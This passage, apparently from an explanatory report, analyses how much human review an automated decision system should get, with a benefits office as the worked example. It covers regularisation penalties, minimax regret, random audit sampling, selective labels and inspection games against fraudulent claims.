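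The same gap affects their prediction that the best level of automation falls as failures become more frequent or more severe. At a corner, that level may not change at all. For example, the linear office reviews nothing at an error rate of 1%, and still reviews nothing at 3.6%.

Whether real harm curves bend upwards is an open question, which Srivastava and Sah do not settle. They mention a straight line, a threshold and an S-shaped logistic curve as possible forms for the probability of harm. The straight line has no bend, the threshold is a sudden jump, and the logistic curve bends downwards in its upper half, so none of them reliably produces a bowl-shaped cost curve.

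Their credit example also doesn't show whether costs follow a straight line or a curve, because it gives invented figures for only two levels of automation. A lender handles 1,000 applications a month, of which 3% involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. At an automation level of 0.9, 85% of failures do harm, and at 0.1 only 15% do. Moving to the lower level prevents $1.05 million of expected loss a month for $100,000 of oversight. If costs change in a straight line between the two levels, the lower level is cheapest, but a curve through the same two points could have its minimum somewhere in between.

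### How an insurer's discount can lead to partial review

*Algorithmic Insurance* uses particular curves to calculate a review share. Its case study is of AI that reads mammograms at a screening service with 50,000 examinations a year and a diagnostic clinic with 6,000. Having a radiologist read every image would cost the screening service about $1.75 million a year, at a Medicare fee of $34.93 per reading, and the clinic about $270,000, at $45.29 per reading. The model assumes that having a radiologist read every image would halve the losses and the insurance premium.

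For a partial review share r, it assumes that the cost of review is proportional to r³ and the reduction in the premium to r^1.5. Both exponents are modelling choices. Because the cost rises faster than the benefit, the firm should stop at 33% review in screening and 46% in the diagnostic clinic. The net benefit is $63,300 a year (4.8% of the premium) in screening and $27,200 a year (7.9%) in the clinic.

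The cubic cost is hard to accept because it implies that reading a third of the screening images costs about $3.80 an image, roughly a ninth of the fee used for full review. The paper's reason is that partial review can focus on the cases the system flags as uncertain, while complete review needs more reader capacity. A shortage of radiologists could make the last readings expensive, but it wouldn't explain why the first ones are nearly free.

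Focusing on uncertain cases should affect the benefit more than the cost, since the first readings would catch the most errors. With an exponent of 1.5, the first readings instead bring the least benefit, and the first tenth of them brings only about 3% of the total.

The model gives very different answers if every reading costs the standard fee. With the original benefit curve, the firm should review nothing in either setting. With a benefit proportional to the square root of r, which is closer to targeted review, the best share to review is about 4% in screening and 10% in the clinic.

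The cost exponent is always at least 2 in the paper's sensitivity tests, which helps explain why partial review is nearly always best in them. The size of the best share varies much more, from 1% to 73% in screening.

Changing what the firm counts as a benefit has a larger effect. The 33% and 46% are for a firm that considers only its premium. If it also counts the losses it would bear itself and the cost of holding capital against them, the benefit of review is 12 times as large in screening and 33 times as large in the clinic. Full review is then best in both settings. This would also be true at the standard fee per reading, so the result no longer depends on the disputed cost curve.

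Much of the added benefit comes from avoiding follow-up tests after false alarms, which make up 84% of the expected loss in screening and 95% in the clinic. The case for full review therefore depends on radiologists also preventing half of these tests, and the model leaves out any errors the radiologists might introduce.

### Paying for a more accurate machine

The machine's cost can also rise steeply. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can pay to make its AI more accurate. Accuracy improves with more training data, more computing and larger models, but each further improvement requires a bigger increase in these than the last. The firm compares this rising cost with the wages that a better system saves.

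In the model, the wages saved depend on how much uncertainty the AI leaves for a person to resolve. If an image could belong to any of eight equally likely categories, a person needs three yes-or-no questions to identify it. If an AI system narrows the choice to two categories, the person needs only one question, which saves two-thirds of their time on the image. If looking at images is 60% of the job, the firm saves 40% of the labour.

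A firm should not automate if fixed development costs exceed the wages it could save. If improving the AI's accuracy starts to cost more than it saves before the AI meets the standard the task requires, the firm should automate partially, stopping at that point and having people do the rest. If accuracy stays cheap enough all the way to that standard, full automation is best.

Using data on 420 tasks that involve computer vision, Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such work, mostly through partial automation.

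The firm in this model chooses accuracy, not review share. People always finish the work to the required standard, so the firm never decides how many machine errors to let through. If an office chooses both accuracy and review share, a convex cost of accuracy does not remove the corner solution for review.

To see why, suppose software with a 5% error rate costs the benefits office $1 per decision, and halving the error rate doubles that cost. For each review share, the table shows the error rate that minimizes total cost.

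| Review share | Best machine error rate | Machine cost per decision | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | $2.24 | $4.47 |
| 25% | 2.5% | $2.00 | $4.74 |
| 50% | 2.9% | $1.72 | $4.95 |
| 75% | 3.6% | $1.40 | $5.05 |
| 100% | 5.1% | $0.97 | $4.95 |

The best accuracy is an interior solution in every row, but the best review share is 0%. For any one machine, cost is a straight line in the review share. Choosing the best machine at each share traces the lowest of many straight lines. The resulting curve can only bend downwards, like a dome, so the lowest cost is at one end. If accuracy cost twice as much, the office would move to the other corner, full review, with an error rate of 7.3%.

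Rising machine cost does lead to partial review if the office has to pay for each kind of claim separately. For example, the office might require the software to meet a standard for each kind of claim before it stops reviewing that kind, starting with single adults and ending with families who have three irregular incomes. At a 3% error rate, each unreviewed claim saves the office $0.57. If bringing the software up to standard for a share a of claims costs $0.40a² per decision, the office saves most by doing so for 71% of claims and having people review the other 29%.

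The number of claims also matters, because a firm pays for most of this development only once. Li and colleagues find that a provider that serves many firms can spread the cost over far more work and afford a more accurate system. More tasks are then worth automating, and the AI typically does the large majority of each one. The best review share could therefore be lower for a small benefits office that buys such a service than for one that builds its own.

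## What does a regularisation term do, and when is it justified?

A regularisation term is a term that a modeller adds to the cost equation to pull the review share away from the extremes or towards a chosen value. Tired reviewers, queues and compounding errors can also make partial review cheapest, because they stop total cost from changing in a straight line with the review share. A regularisation term can turn a corner solution into a partial one even if no cost in the office behaves that way, so the manager needs to know what the term stands for.

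### Where the device comes from

Statisticians use regularisation when they fit a model with many coefficients to limited data. Without it, the model fits noise in the data and some coefficients come out too large. A penalty on the squared size of the coefficients pulls them towards zero, and the statistician can choose the penalty's weight by checking predictions on data left out of the fit. *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* (2011) describes this kind of penalty as a prior belief about the size of the coefficients.

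In optimisation, the reasons for adding a penalty are mostly computational. A linear program, in which all costs and limits are linear, has a solution at a corner of the allowed range. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, notes that entropy penalties are the basis of the fastest known algorithms for optimal transport, the problem of moving quantities between places at the lowest cost. A penalty can also make solutions more stable. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) gives the example of a triangle of allowed decisions, where the direction of the costs determines which corner is best. The review share has only two corners, but it jumps between them in the same way at an error rate of 3.70%.

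These users still want the answer to the original problem. Weed's results concern how closely the penalised solution approximates the linear optimum, so any remaining distance from the corner is an error. A manager who adds a penalty to move the solution away from the corner has the opposite purpose, and the penalty's success as a computational method is no evidence that partial review is cheaper.

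### A quadratic penalty

The quadratic version adds (m/2)(r − r₀)² to the cost per decision, where r₀ is a reference share and m is the weight. The slope of total cost becomes k + m(r − r₀), which is zero at

r* = r₀ − k/m.

If this falls below 0 or above 1, the best share is the nearer end.

At a 5% machine error rate, k is −$1.05. With r₀ = 0 and m = 2.1, the best review share is 1.05/2.1, or 50%. Doubling m to 4.2 halves that share to 25%. If m is 1.05 or less, the formula gives at least 100%, so the best share stays at the 100% corner.

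Linear programs in general behave this way. *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs* (2024) shows that as a quadratic penalty weakens, the solution moves along straight segments and reaches an optimum of the original problem while the penalty is still positive. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (2025) adds that finding this threshold requires first solving the original problem. In the benefits office, the threshold is 1.05 because k is −1.05, and a manager who knows k already knows the solution to the linear problem.

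The reference share matters as much as the weight. At a 3% error rate, k is +$0.57, and a penalty centred on zero leaves the best review share at zero because both parts of the cost are lowest there. With a reference share of r₀ = 0.5 and a weight of m = 2.1, the best share is 23%.

### An entropy term

The second form adds

T[r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)],

where T is the weight. This quantity is zero at both ends and negative in between, so it works as a discount for mixing, worth up to 69 cents per decision when T is 1. Setting the slope of total cost to zero gives

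r* = 1/(1 + exp(k/T)).

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function, and economists call models of choice that use it logit models.

| T | Best share at p = 5% | Best share at p = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 24% |
| 1 | 74% | 36% |
| 5 | 55% | 47% |

The best share never reaches a corner, because the discount for mixing is infinitely steep there, but it gets close quickly as T falls. At a 5% error rate, the unreviewed share falls from 26% at T = 1 to 11% at 0.5, 1.5% at 0.25 and 0.02% at 0.125. Weed credits Cominetti and San Martín with showing that this convergence is exponentially fast for linear programs, and adds explicit bounds for any given weight. When T is large, the term outweighs the evidence, and the share is near 50% whatever the error rate.

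### Why an absolute-value penalty fails

Unlike the quadratic penalty, a penalty of m|r| keeps total cost a straight line. Since r is never negative, the penalty equals mr, and total cost becomes 5 + (k + m)r. At a 5% error rate, the office should review everything if m is below 1.05 and nothing if m is above it. The penalty has the same effect as raising the wage for each check.

Centring the regularisation term on a reference share r₀, as m|r − r₀|, puts a kink in the cost line at r₀. The slope is k − m below r₀ and k + m above it. With k = −1.05, cost falls until r₀, then keeps falling if m is below 1.05 and rises if m is above 1.05. The best share is therefore 100% in the first case and r₀, which the modeller chose, in the second.

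### What an unjustified penalty costs

The quadratic penalty has a similar but less obvious weakness. When r₀ is zero, r* = 1.05/m, so a manager can get any positive share by choosing m. If the linear model is true, any difference between that share and the linear optimum costs the office money.

| Share the manager wants | Weight that produces it | Extra cost per decision, compared with full review | Extra cost per day |
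|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4 | $0.263 | $2,625 |
| 50% | 2.1 | $0.525 | $5,250 |
| 25% | 4.2 | $0.788 | $7,875 |
| 10% | 10.5 | $0.945 | $9,450 |

The office pays the extra cost in money and in harm to claimants, while the penalised equation presents the chosen share as the optimum.

One way to expose an arbitrary weight is to calculate the penalty it implies for full review. With m = 2.1 and r₀ = 0, the penalty at r = 1 is $1.05 per decision, or $10,500 a day, which exactly cancels the saving from review. If nobody can say who receives that money or suffers that harm, the office has no reason to act as if the cost existed.

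One possible defence of the penalty is that it keeps staffing more stable. With r₀ = 0.5 and m = 2.1, a rise in the error rate from 3.6% to 3.8% moves the best share only from 46% to 54%, which requires about five more reviewers instead of 63. Under the linear model, this stability costs at most about $1,300 a day, and it costs nothing at a 5% error rate, where the formula gives full review. That may be worthwhile for an office whose error rate stays near break-even. But the jump is expensive because the office has to hire and dismiss people, and it can put a price on that directly.

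### Penalties that stand for a real cost

A regularisation term is justified if it describes a cost the office incurs. *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* builds its method around such terms. Its regularisation term can be the cost of the best solution to a scheduling problem, which the computer has to solve again each time it evaluates the model. Such a term may have no simple formula, and the office's costs don't always produce a quadratic term.

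Suppose, for example, that the office has staff to review half the claims during normal hours and must pay overtime to review more. At time and a half, an overtime check costs $3 and saves a net 5 cents, so the office should review everything. At double pay, it costs $4 and loses 95 cents, so the office should stop at 50%. A flat overtime rate puts a kink in the cost line, just as the absolute-value penalty does, and the best share of claims to review is at the kink or at one end of the range.

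A quadratic term is justified only if the cost of each further check rises steadily as the share reviewed grows. If the wage cost of the next check rose from $2 at no review to $4 at full review, the extra cost would be r² per decision. Then m would be 2, and the best share to review would be 52.5%. If the wage cost rose only to $3, m would be 1 and full review would remain cheapest. The tired team in the earlier example has a cost curve of the same shape, with a weight that comes from the fall in its catch rate.

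The cost of changing the number of reviewers works in a similar way, with r₀ as the share of claims the office reviews now. Suppose that share is 20% and each new reviewer costs a flat $5,000 to recruit and train, which makes the hiring cost another absolute-value penalty. Reviewing every claim would take 50 hires, cost $250,000 and save $8,400 a day. The office should hire all 50 if the manager expects the error rate to stay at 5% for more than about 30 days, and otherwise none.

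Hiring many people at once may cost more per person, because experienced reviewers have to stop work to train them. Suppose hiring n people in one month costs $100 × n². Fifty hires still cost $250,000, but the tenth hire adds $1,900 and the fiftieth adds $9,900. Spreading this cost over the 300,000 decisions in a 30-day month gives a quadratic penalty with m = 2.6, and the best share for that month is 60%.

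The next month, the office starts from 60%. If the trainers are free again, the same calculation takes it to 100%. Adjustment costs justify moving in steps, and staying put when the error rate may soon change back, but not staying at 60% permanently.

### Does the logit share have a foundation?

The entropy term looks more arbitrary than a wage bill, but economists have derived the logit formula from two accounts of how people choose. One is rational inattention, in which finding out about the options costs something and people buy only as much information as it is worth to them. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, measure information by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions a person needs to ask. If each unit of information costs λ, the probability of choosing option i when its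 true payoff is vᵢ is

Pᵢ = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ).

Pᵢ⁰ is the probability of choosing option i before learning anything about the true payoffs. If the options look alike in advance, these probabilities are equal and cancel. For a choice between review, with payoff −k, and no review, with payoff 0, the result is then the entropy formula with T = λ.

This doesn't support reviewing 74% of claims in the running example. Matějka and McKay show that a person never chooses an option that is worse than another in every possible state. A manager who knows that k is −$1.05 has nothing left to find out and should review every claim.

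If the manager instead thinks error rates of 3% and 5% are equally likely, review looks better before the manager gathers any information. With λ = 1, the full formula then gives a 96% chance of choosing review if the rate is 5% and an 81% chance if it is 3%. The plain logit gives 74% and 36%. If λ is above about 1.28, the manager gathers no information and always chooses full review, which is a corner solution again. These percentages are the chances that one manager makes a single choice for the whole office, not shares of claims.

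The theory fits better where somebody makes a separate choice about each claim. For example, a clerk might glance at each claim and decide whether to send it to a reviewer. Suppose half the claims have a 5% chance of being wrong and half have a 2.4% chance, so k is −$1.05 for the first group and +$1.05 for the second. With λ = 1, the clerk sends 74% of the first group and 26% of the second. The formula here predicts how often a busy person will get the choice wrong, which is useful for forecasting the reviewers' workload. The manager should still want the clerk to send all of the first group and none of the second.

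The other account is that claims differ in ways the model leaves out. Suppose the net cost of reviewing a claim is k plus a varying amount that the office can see but the modeller can't. If this amount follows a logistic distribution with scale T, the fraction of claims worth reviewing is exactly 1/(1 + exp(k/T)). With T = 1, error probabilities have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around the 5% average, and 74% of claims are worth reviewing.

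Partial review is cheaper here, provided the office picks the right claims. Reviewing the 74% of claims for which review saves more than it costs brings the cost to $3.65 per decision, compared with $3.95 for full review. Reviewing a random 74% costs $4.22. The 57-cent difference between the two selections is exactly the value of the entropy term at that share, so the term measures what targeting saves. An office that uses the formula to set the share but picks claims at random gets none of that saving.

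Matějka and McKay point out that this derivation needs noise with a particular distribution, and that nobody has given a clear reason why real disturbances should follow it. In the benefits office, the logistic curve would give about 2% of claims an error probability below zero, so it can only be an approximation. An office that can estimate the risk of each claim doesn't need the curve, because it can count the claims above the break-even rate.

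### Minimax regret

A third defence of partial review applies when the manager doesn't know whether k is positive or negative and is unwilling to assign probabilities. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but not which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. A health agency can split the risk this way, though an individual patient can't. An office can likewise review only some claims, although each household either gets a review or doesn't.

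The minimax-regret rule is to choose the share with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Suppose k could be anywhere from −$1.05 to +$0.57.

- If k is −$1.05, full review would have been best, and a share r falls short by 1.05(1 − r).
- If k is +$0.57, no review would have been best, and a share r falls short by 0.57r.

Values of k between these two produce smaller regrets. Raising r shrinks one of the two regrets and enlarges the other, so the larger of them is smallest where they are equal:

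1.05(1 − r) = 0.57r, so r = 1.05/1.62 = 0.65.

| Review share | Daily regret if k = −$1.05 | Daily regret if k = +$0.57 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,500 | $0 | $10,500 |
| 50% | $5,250 | $2,850 | $5,250 |
| 65% | $3,694 | $3,694 | $3,694 |
| 100% | $0 | $5,700 | $5,700 |

This matches Manski's formula for an innovation whose benefit is uncertain. The fraction of people who should receive the innovation is its greatest possible gain over the status quo, divided by the difference between its best and worst possible outcomes.

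*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives a version of the formula for two options that are both uncertain, but it is easy to misuse here. A decision costs between $3 and $5 without review and between $3.57 and $3.95 with full review. Putting these ranges into the formula gives 60%, not 65%, because the calculation then includes cases where the software has a 5% error rate on unreviewed claims and a 3% rate on reviewed ones. The software is the same under both policies, so the manager should put bounds on k itself.

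A Bayesian would object that the manager should assign probabilities to the possibilities, however rough, and minimise expected cost. That again gives a corner solution. If rates of 3% and 5% are equally likely, the expected cost of the 65% share is about $840 a day higher than that of full review. If those are the only two possible rates, the 65% share minimises expected cost only when the manager puts the chance of the 5% rate at exactly 35.2%, and then every other share has the same expected cost.

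The rule also depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the manager allows that the error rate might be as high as 7%, the lowest k becomes −$2.67 and the best share rises to 82%, however unlikely 7% may be. The bounds replace the penalty's weight, and a manager can adjust them just as easily to get a preferred result, so they need evidence from an audit or a record of past software failures.

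Caution alone doesn't lead to reviewing only some of the decisions. The maximin rule chooses the policy with the best worst case. Whatever share of decisions the office reviews, the worst case is the 5% error rate, so the maximin policy is to review every decision.

Reviewing only some of a group of identical claims also treats equal households unequally. Manski distinguishes equal treatment beforehand, when everyone has the same chance of each treatment, from equal treatment afterwards, when everyone gets the same one. The public accepts random tax audits, airport screening and jury service, which are equal only beforehand, though governments didn't introduce them to cope with uncertainty about which policy works. But missing a review might cost a household a month's benefit, which is worse than the nuisance of being audited.

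A partial share chosen this way should change as the manager learns more. In Manski's example of a school programme, the planner starts by enrolling 32.5% of students and recalculates the share every year as results narrow the range. The share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

### When the weight comes from sampling error

Minimax regret needs bounds, but the office may have only an estimate from an audit. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, derive the share of people to treat from the estimate and its standard error. Their example is a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, where the alternative is worth zero. The usual rule would treat everyone, but it would treat no one if one success had been a failure. Their rule would treat 54%, or 46% if that outcome changed.

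They get this by minimising the average of squared regret, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The worst-case version of their rule is a logit with no free parameter. For the benefits office it is

r = 1/(1 + exp(2.46 × k̂/s)),

where k̂ is the estimate of k and s is its standard error. This is the entropy formula with T equal to about 0.41 standard errors. Suppose an audit finds that 4% of decisions are wrong, so k̂ is −$0.24.

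| Claims in the audit | Standard error of k̂ | Implied T | Review share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.59 | 0.65 | 59% |
| 1,000 | $0.50 | 0.20 | 76% |
| 10,000 | $0.16 | 0.065 | 98% |

The size of the audit determines the weight on the regularisation term, so the manager can't tune it to reach a preferred share of decisions for human review. As the evidence improves, that share moves to a corner, where humans review either every decision or none.

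Squaring regret is still a value judgment, and it can raise average regret. Kitagawa and colleagues simulated a treatment with a true benefit of 1 and a single noisy measurement of it. The all-or-nothing rule had an average regret of 0.159 and a 16% chance of the largest possible regret. The squared-regret rule cut the chance of a regret above 0.95 to 1.4%, but its average regret was 0.209, almost a third higher. Avoiding a rare large mistake might matter a lot to a small office that could run out of money, while a large agency that makes many such choices has more reason to care about the average.

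Auditing more claims gives a more precise estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't show how much harm, in dollars, a missed payment does to a family. When data can only narrow an effect to a range, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, find that the best share under squared regret moves towards 50% as the range widens. For ordinary minimax regret, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that if the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules are equally good, and all of them sometimes randomise. Minimax regret may then give a manager a reason to divide the claims but no reason to choose a particular division.

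### Can the manager estimate the weight?

A penalty is justified if the manager can estimate its weight from something other than the share of claims they want reviewed. They could use payroll records, training costs, the spread of risk among claims or the standard error of an audit.

The office's past choices don't justify a regularisation term. If the office has always reviewed 20% of claims, a quadratic penalty with m = 5.25 and r₀ = 0 makes 20% look optimal at a 5% error rate, but that value of m only restates the habit. Economists estimate models of inattention from people's choices, and *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) develops a flexible family of them from Matějka and McKay's work. The office could use such a model to infer the clerk's cost of information from how often the clerk sends on claims of known risk. But the model would describe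 how the clerk chooses, which is different from how the office should choose.

Even when a regularisation term is used only to describe choices, the choices alone don't identify their cause. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a given set of prior beliefs, a rational-inattention model can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model in a broad class based on unobserved differences. If 74% of claims go to review, the clerk may be making mistakes, or may have noticed something in the other 26%. Better screening would save money only if the clerk is making mistakes, and the manager would have to audit the other 26% to find out.

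A manager without a good estimate of the weight can still show how the answer depends on it. *Algorithmic Insurance* varies the exponent in its cost of oversight and finds that a steeper rise near full review raises the best partial share, because moderate review becomes cheaper by comparison. In the benefits office, with r₀ = 0, the manager only needs to know whether m is above or below 1.05 to choose between full and partial review.

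A short trial could estimate m. If m is 2.1, raising the review share from 20% to 40% should cost $1,260 a day more than the linear model predicts. If the extra cost turns out to be $300 a day, m is about 0.5, and the office should review every claim.

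## Why review a random sample when the model says review none?

If all claims are alike and the software gets 3% of them wrong, the linear model's cheapest policy is to review none. That calculation assumes the 3% is known and that nothing the office does will change it. But an office that reviews nothing can't tell if the error rate changes, and people who learn that nobody is checking may start submitting false claims. Either problem can justify checking some claims at random, even if the average check costs more than it saves.

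### How many checks does an estimate need?

If auditors check n random claims, the standard error of the estimated error rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 4%, a standard error of half a percentage point requires

n = 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.005² = 1,536,

or about 1,540 checks. That is 1.5% of 100,000 decisions, which the benefits office makes in ten days. An estimate of 4% would then mean that the true rate is probably between 3% and 5%. This is precise enough to notice an update that has doubled the error rate from 3% to 6%.

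The number of checks needed depends on the precision the manager wants and hardly at all on the number of decisions. An office that made 10,000 decisions would have to check 1,500 of them, or 15%, and one that made 10 million would have to check the same number, or 0.015%. According to figures in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the US tax agency used 13,403 research audits to estimate non-compliance among about 133 million returns for 2006, which means it audited about one return in 10,000 for this purpose.

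### Why the sample has to be random

Suppose the office reviews its 3,000 moderate and complex claims a day but doesn't review the 7,000 simple ones. A software update then raises the error rate for simple claims from 0.5% to 5%. The office now makes 315 more mistakes a day, at a cost of $31,500, and its reviewers see none of them.

Checking a random 1% of the simple claims would have a net cost of about $180 a day. After five days, reviewers would have changed about 17 of these decisions instead of the usual five, so the manager would know to look at the update.

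Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. It arises when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). Medical researchers have long known a version of it as verification bias, in which only the patients doctors send for a definitive test have a confirmed diagnosis.

Statistical adjustment can't always fill the gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the selection. For example, the benefits office can't give extra weight to reviewed simple claims if it hasn't reviewed any.

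If a clerk chooses claims for review using something the office doesn't record, such as the tone of a phone call, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single estimate, it assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same records, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. A random sample meets both conditions by design.

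Cases don't need an equal chance of selection, as long as the office knows each case's chance and weights the results to correct for it. In the IRS research audits for 2006, the average adjustment was $2,258 per return before weighting and $964 after. The IRS also audits returns that a risk model selects, but it never uses those audits to estimate the tax gap or to retrain the model.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

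The share of sampled decisions that reviewers change is not the machine's error rate. It is

dp + (1 − p)f,

because reviewers miss some errors and spoil some right decisions. At a true error rate of 4%, they change 4.2% of decisions, so the two mistakes almost cancel. At a true rate of 1%, they change 1.8%, and a manager who took that at face value would think the software nearly twice as bad as it is.

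If a supervisor confirms every change, the false corrections drop out and the observed rate is dp, the share of errors reviewers catch times the true error rate. The manager then divides by 0.8, so an observed 3.2% means a true rate of 4%. Dividing also magnifies the sampling error, so getting the standard error down to half a percentage point now takes about 1,940 checks. A larger sample can't fix a wrong value of d. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the same 3.2% means a true rate of 5.3%. The office has to measure d separately, by having a second person recheck some claims thoroughly or by planting known errors.

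### What is the information worth?

Each extra check tells the manager less than the one before. A simple model of the total cost is

cn + V/n,

where cn is the cost of the checks and V/n is the expected loss from acting on an imprecise estimate. The slope, c − V/n², is zero at

n = √(V/c).

In the benefits office, the V/n term follows from the linear model. A smaller standard error makes wrong choices rarer and confines them to rates close to the 3.70% break-even rate, where each one loses little. The expected loss therefore falls with the square of the standard error, which is proportional to 1/n.

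Suppose the manager thinks every error rate from 2% to 5% is equally likely, and the estimate will guide 100,000 decisions. V is about $4.8 million, and the best sample is about 1,550 claims. The checks cost $3,100, and the remaining mistakes cost another $3,100. Without a sample, the manager would review nothing because the average possible rate is 3.5%. This would lose an average of $22,700 compared with the choice of someone who knew the true rate.

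A rough guess at V is good enough, because a sample half or twice the best size raises the total by only 25%. If the estimate applies to ten times as many decisions, the best sample size grows about threefold, so the share of decisions sampled falls from 1.6% to 0.5%.

### When people respond to the review share

The software's own misreadings don't depend on how many claims people check. Applicants and suppliers, however, may adjust to the review share. Suppose a false claim gains the claimant $20, after allowing for the trouble of faking it, and anyone the office catches pays a $200 penalty. The expected gain from cheating is

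20 − r × 0.8 × 200 = 20 − 160r,

which reaches zero at a review share of 12.5%. (If the cheat also has to give back the $20, 11.4% is enough.)

Now suppose the software gets 3% of decisions wrong by itself, and another 4% of claims are false whenever cheating pays.

| Review share | Wrong before review | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | $7.00 |
| 10% | 7% | $6.73 |
| 12.5% | 3% | $3.07 |
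| 50% | 3% | $3.29 |
| 100% | 3% | $3.57 |

The cheapest share to review is 12.5%, an interior solution. A manager who kept updating the error rate and re-solving the linear model would never settle on it. At a 7% error rate, the model's solution is full review, which ends the cheating and lowers the error rate to 3%. The solution then becomes no review, and the cheating starts again.

The 1.5% sample is large enough to estimate the error rate, but it would deter nobody here. The expected penalty would be about $2.50, and the full penalty would have to be over $1,600 to cancel a $20 gain.

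*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) uses the same logic in a model of people who can fake the information a scoring system uses. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a further cost of 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.3 and the applicant fakes, but with a 40% chance it rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

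The applicant's choice depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so the benefits office could double the penalty to $400 and review 6.25% of claims instead of 12.5%. The two policies affect honest people differently. At 12.5%, reviewers wrongly overturn about 12 correct decisions a day, and if the office treats these as fraud, 12 honest households each pay $200. At 6.25%, six households each pay $400, which may harm a poor family more than twice as much as paying $200. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checking.

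They also find that some cheating can remain under the best policy when people differ in what they stand to lose. Differences in gains have a similar effect in the benefits office. Someone who could gain $100 would stay honest only if the review share were at least 62.5%. Raising the share to that level would be worthwhile only if more than about 32 of the day's 10,000 claims came from such people.

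### Which claims should face a check?

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed contracts between two people when only one of them sees the outcome of an investment or a risk, and checking it costs money. Without a check, the payment must be fixed, because it can't depend on what only one side knows. If the contract must either always or never check a given report, Townsend shows that, under his assumptions, it should check only low reported outcomes. For example, lenders audit a firm only when it says it can't pay the fixed sum it owes. Similarly, an insured person bears small losses without making a claim and has to prove large ones. A benefits office pays people who report low incomes, so those are the reports worth checking.

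Townsend then shows, in an example with two possible outcomes, that checking low reports at random can be better than checking all of them. When a check is certain, a liar expects to lose far more than is needed to deter lying, so the chance of a check can fall somewhat before lying becomes worthwhile. Each avoided check saves money. With the benefits office's numbers, a cheat expects to lose $140 under full review, and the office can cut the share it reviews to 12.5% before that expected loss falls to zero.

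If checks are random, the next choice is whether to check some people with a higher probability than others. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers an agency that helps everyone whose score is above a cut-off, where the score depends partly on what applicants say about themselves. The policy that leaves the least incentive to lie gives everyone who could have gained from lying the same chance of an audit. If one lie were less likely to lead to an audit than another, liars would switch to it. The agency can skip anyone whose official records already decide the outcome, and should always audit a report that can't be true. The proof assumes that lying has no downside apart from the risk of an audit.

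An office that reviews only its riskiest claims is vulnerable to fraud, because a cheat can avoid review by making a claim look simple. An office that worries about both honest errors and fraud could review the riskiest claims and a random 12.5% of the others.

### Announcing the share

Reviewing 12.5% of claims keeps claimants honest only if they believe the checks will happen. Once they are all honest, each check loses $0.57 on average, so the manager could save about $710 a day by quietly stopping.

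Game theorists have studied this kind of conflict since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In the simplest inspection game, an inspector decides whether to check and the other side decides whether to cheat, each without knowing the other's choice. No pair of definite choices is stable. If the other side never cheats, the inspector would rather not check, and if the inspector never checks, the other side would rather cheat.

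In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The office reviews 12.5% of claims. Claimants cheat at the rate q that makes the cost of a review equal to its expected saving, so c = qdL and q = 2/80, or 2.5%.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty would therefore halve the number of reviews and leave cheating at 2.5%. To halve the cheating, the office would have to halve the cost of a check.

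The 2.5% figure excludes false corrections and the software's own mistakes. With both included, review breaks even for the manager at the usual rate, when 3.70% of all decisions are wrong. The software's mistakes account for three percentage points of this, so about 0.7% of claims are false at that point.

An office does better if it can commit in advance to the share of decisions it reviews. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which extends work by Maschler in the 1960s, shows that an inspector who announces a rate should choose the same one as before, but the other side now complies. This lowers the benefits office's cost from $3.70 to $3.07 per decision, saving about $6,300 a day. Claimants are indifferent at exactly 12.5%, so in practice the office would review slightly more.

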